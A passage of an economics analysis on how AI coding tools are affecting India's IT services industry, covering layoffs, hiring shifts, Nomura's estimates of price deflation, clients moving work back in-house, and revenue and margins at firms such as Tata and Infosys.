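Nasscom has an interest in reporting good news, and its totals include hardware and call centres as well as software. The large outsourcing companies did worse. *IT Services* (2026), by the Indian rating agency ICRA, projected that revenue at a sample of them would grow by only 2 to 3 percent in 2025–26. Nasscom says that captive centres, which foreign companies own, were among the industry's main sources of growth. Foreign companies therefore still wanted people in India but increasingly employed them directly, so slow growth at Tata or Infosys does not always mean that AI is doing the work instead.

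Tata Consultancy Services laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025, its largest layoffs ever. Hiring has since recovered somewhat. India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Most of the improvement came from comparison with a 2025 figure that Tata's layoffs had lowered. Other employers were still shrinking in 2026. Semafor's *India's IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026) cites an August Financial Times report that several large ones had cut their staff by as much as 6 percent that year.

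The people losing jobs in India are not mainly beginners. A staffing executive told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they were replacing, especially in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Recent graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of the net increase in staff. One possible reason is that beginners cost less to employ than their experienced colleagues and can use the same AI tools. But Business Standard reported that Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed that campus hiring had fallen overall.

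AI has had a clearer effect on prices. webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026) describes a report in which the investment bank Nomura says AI now saves clients 25 to 40 percent, compared with the 15 to 25 percent discounts suppliers used to offer when contracts were renewed. The cuts are deepest in developing and maintaining applications and in running clients' systems, which is much the same work American companies began sending to India in the 1990s.

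Nomura estimates that these price cuts will reduce the companies' revenue by 3 to 4 percent in 2026–27. This is plausible, because revenue would fall by about 3 to 5 percent if a third of contracts came up for renewal each year and clients got an extra 10 to 15 points off. Nomura expects the pressure to start easing within two to three quarters because most contracts have already had one round of cuts. Systematix, another firm of analysts, is less hopeful and thinks rapid advances in AI could push prices down further even as demand for AI projects grows, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). If models keep improving, clients will have a reason to ask for a second round of cuts.

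Executives told Reuters that customers of Indian IT suppliers were using AI to take tasks back in-house (*AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*, 2026). This can make sense even though Indian programmers can use AI too. At the wages in the 2003 AP story, a ten-hour job cost $600 in America and $100 in India, so sending it abroad saved $500. If a $20 AI agent reduces the job to two hours, it costs $140 in America and $40 in India, and the saving is only $100. A company that spends $150 explaining the job to a supplier and checking the result would have sent it abroad before but would now keep it, so an Indian programmer would lose the job and an American would gain two hours of work.

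New AI work has made up for some of the losses. At Infosys, it rose from 8.2 to 10.5 percent of revenue in a single quarter (Gandharv, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*, 2026). The company's total revenue grew by 1.2 percent in that quarter (EconoTimes, *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth*, 2026), so revenue from everything else must have fallen by about 1 percent. However, companies decide for themselves what counts as AI work, and they may have relabeled some existing projects.

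The slow growth has causes besides AI. The rating agency Crisil, cited in IANS's *India IT Sector Growth Muted Over AI Disruptions* (2026), attributes the four-year slowdown partly to weak client spending and global political uncertainty. Lower prices have not hurt profits much so far. Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026) reports that operating margins in the third quarter of 2026 were unchanged at 24 percent for Tata and 21 percent for Infosys. This suggests that when the companies cut prices, they also cut the labour in each project.

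People have predicted the industry's decline before. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that HfS Research expected automation to eliminate a net 480,000 jobs in India by 2021, while Nasscom expected the industry to have 6.5 to 7 million employees and $350 billion in revenue by 2025. In 2025–26, the industry had 5.95 million employees and $315 billion in revenue, which was less than Nasscom had forecast, but it employed almost two million more people than in 2017. The automation of that time mostly followed fixed routines and could not write a program from a description, so the industry's growth since then is only weak evidence that it will withstand coding agents.
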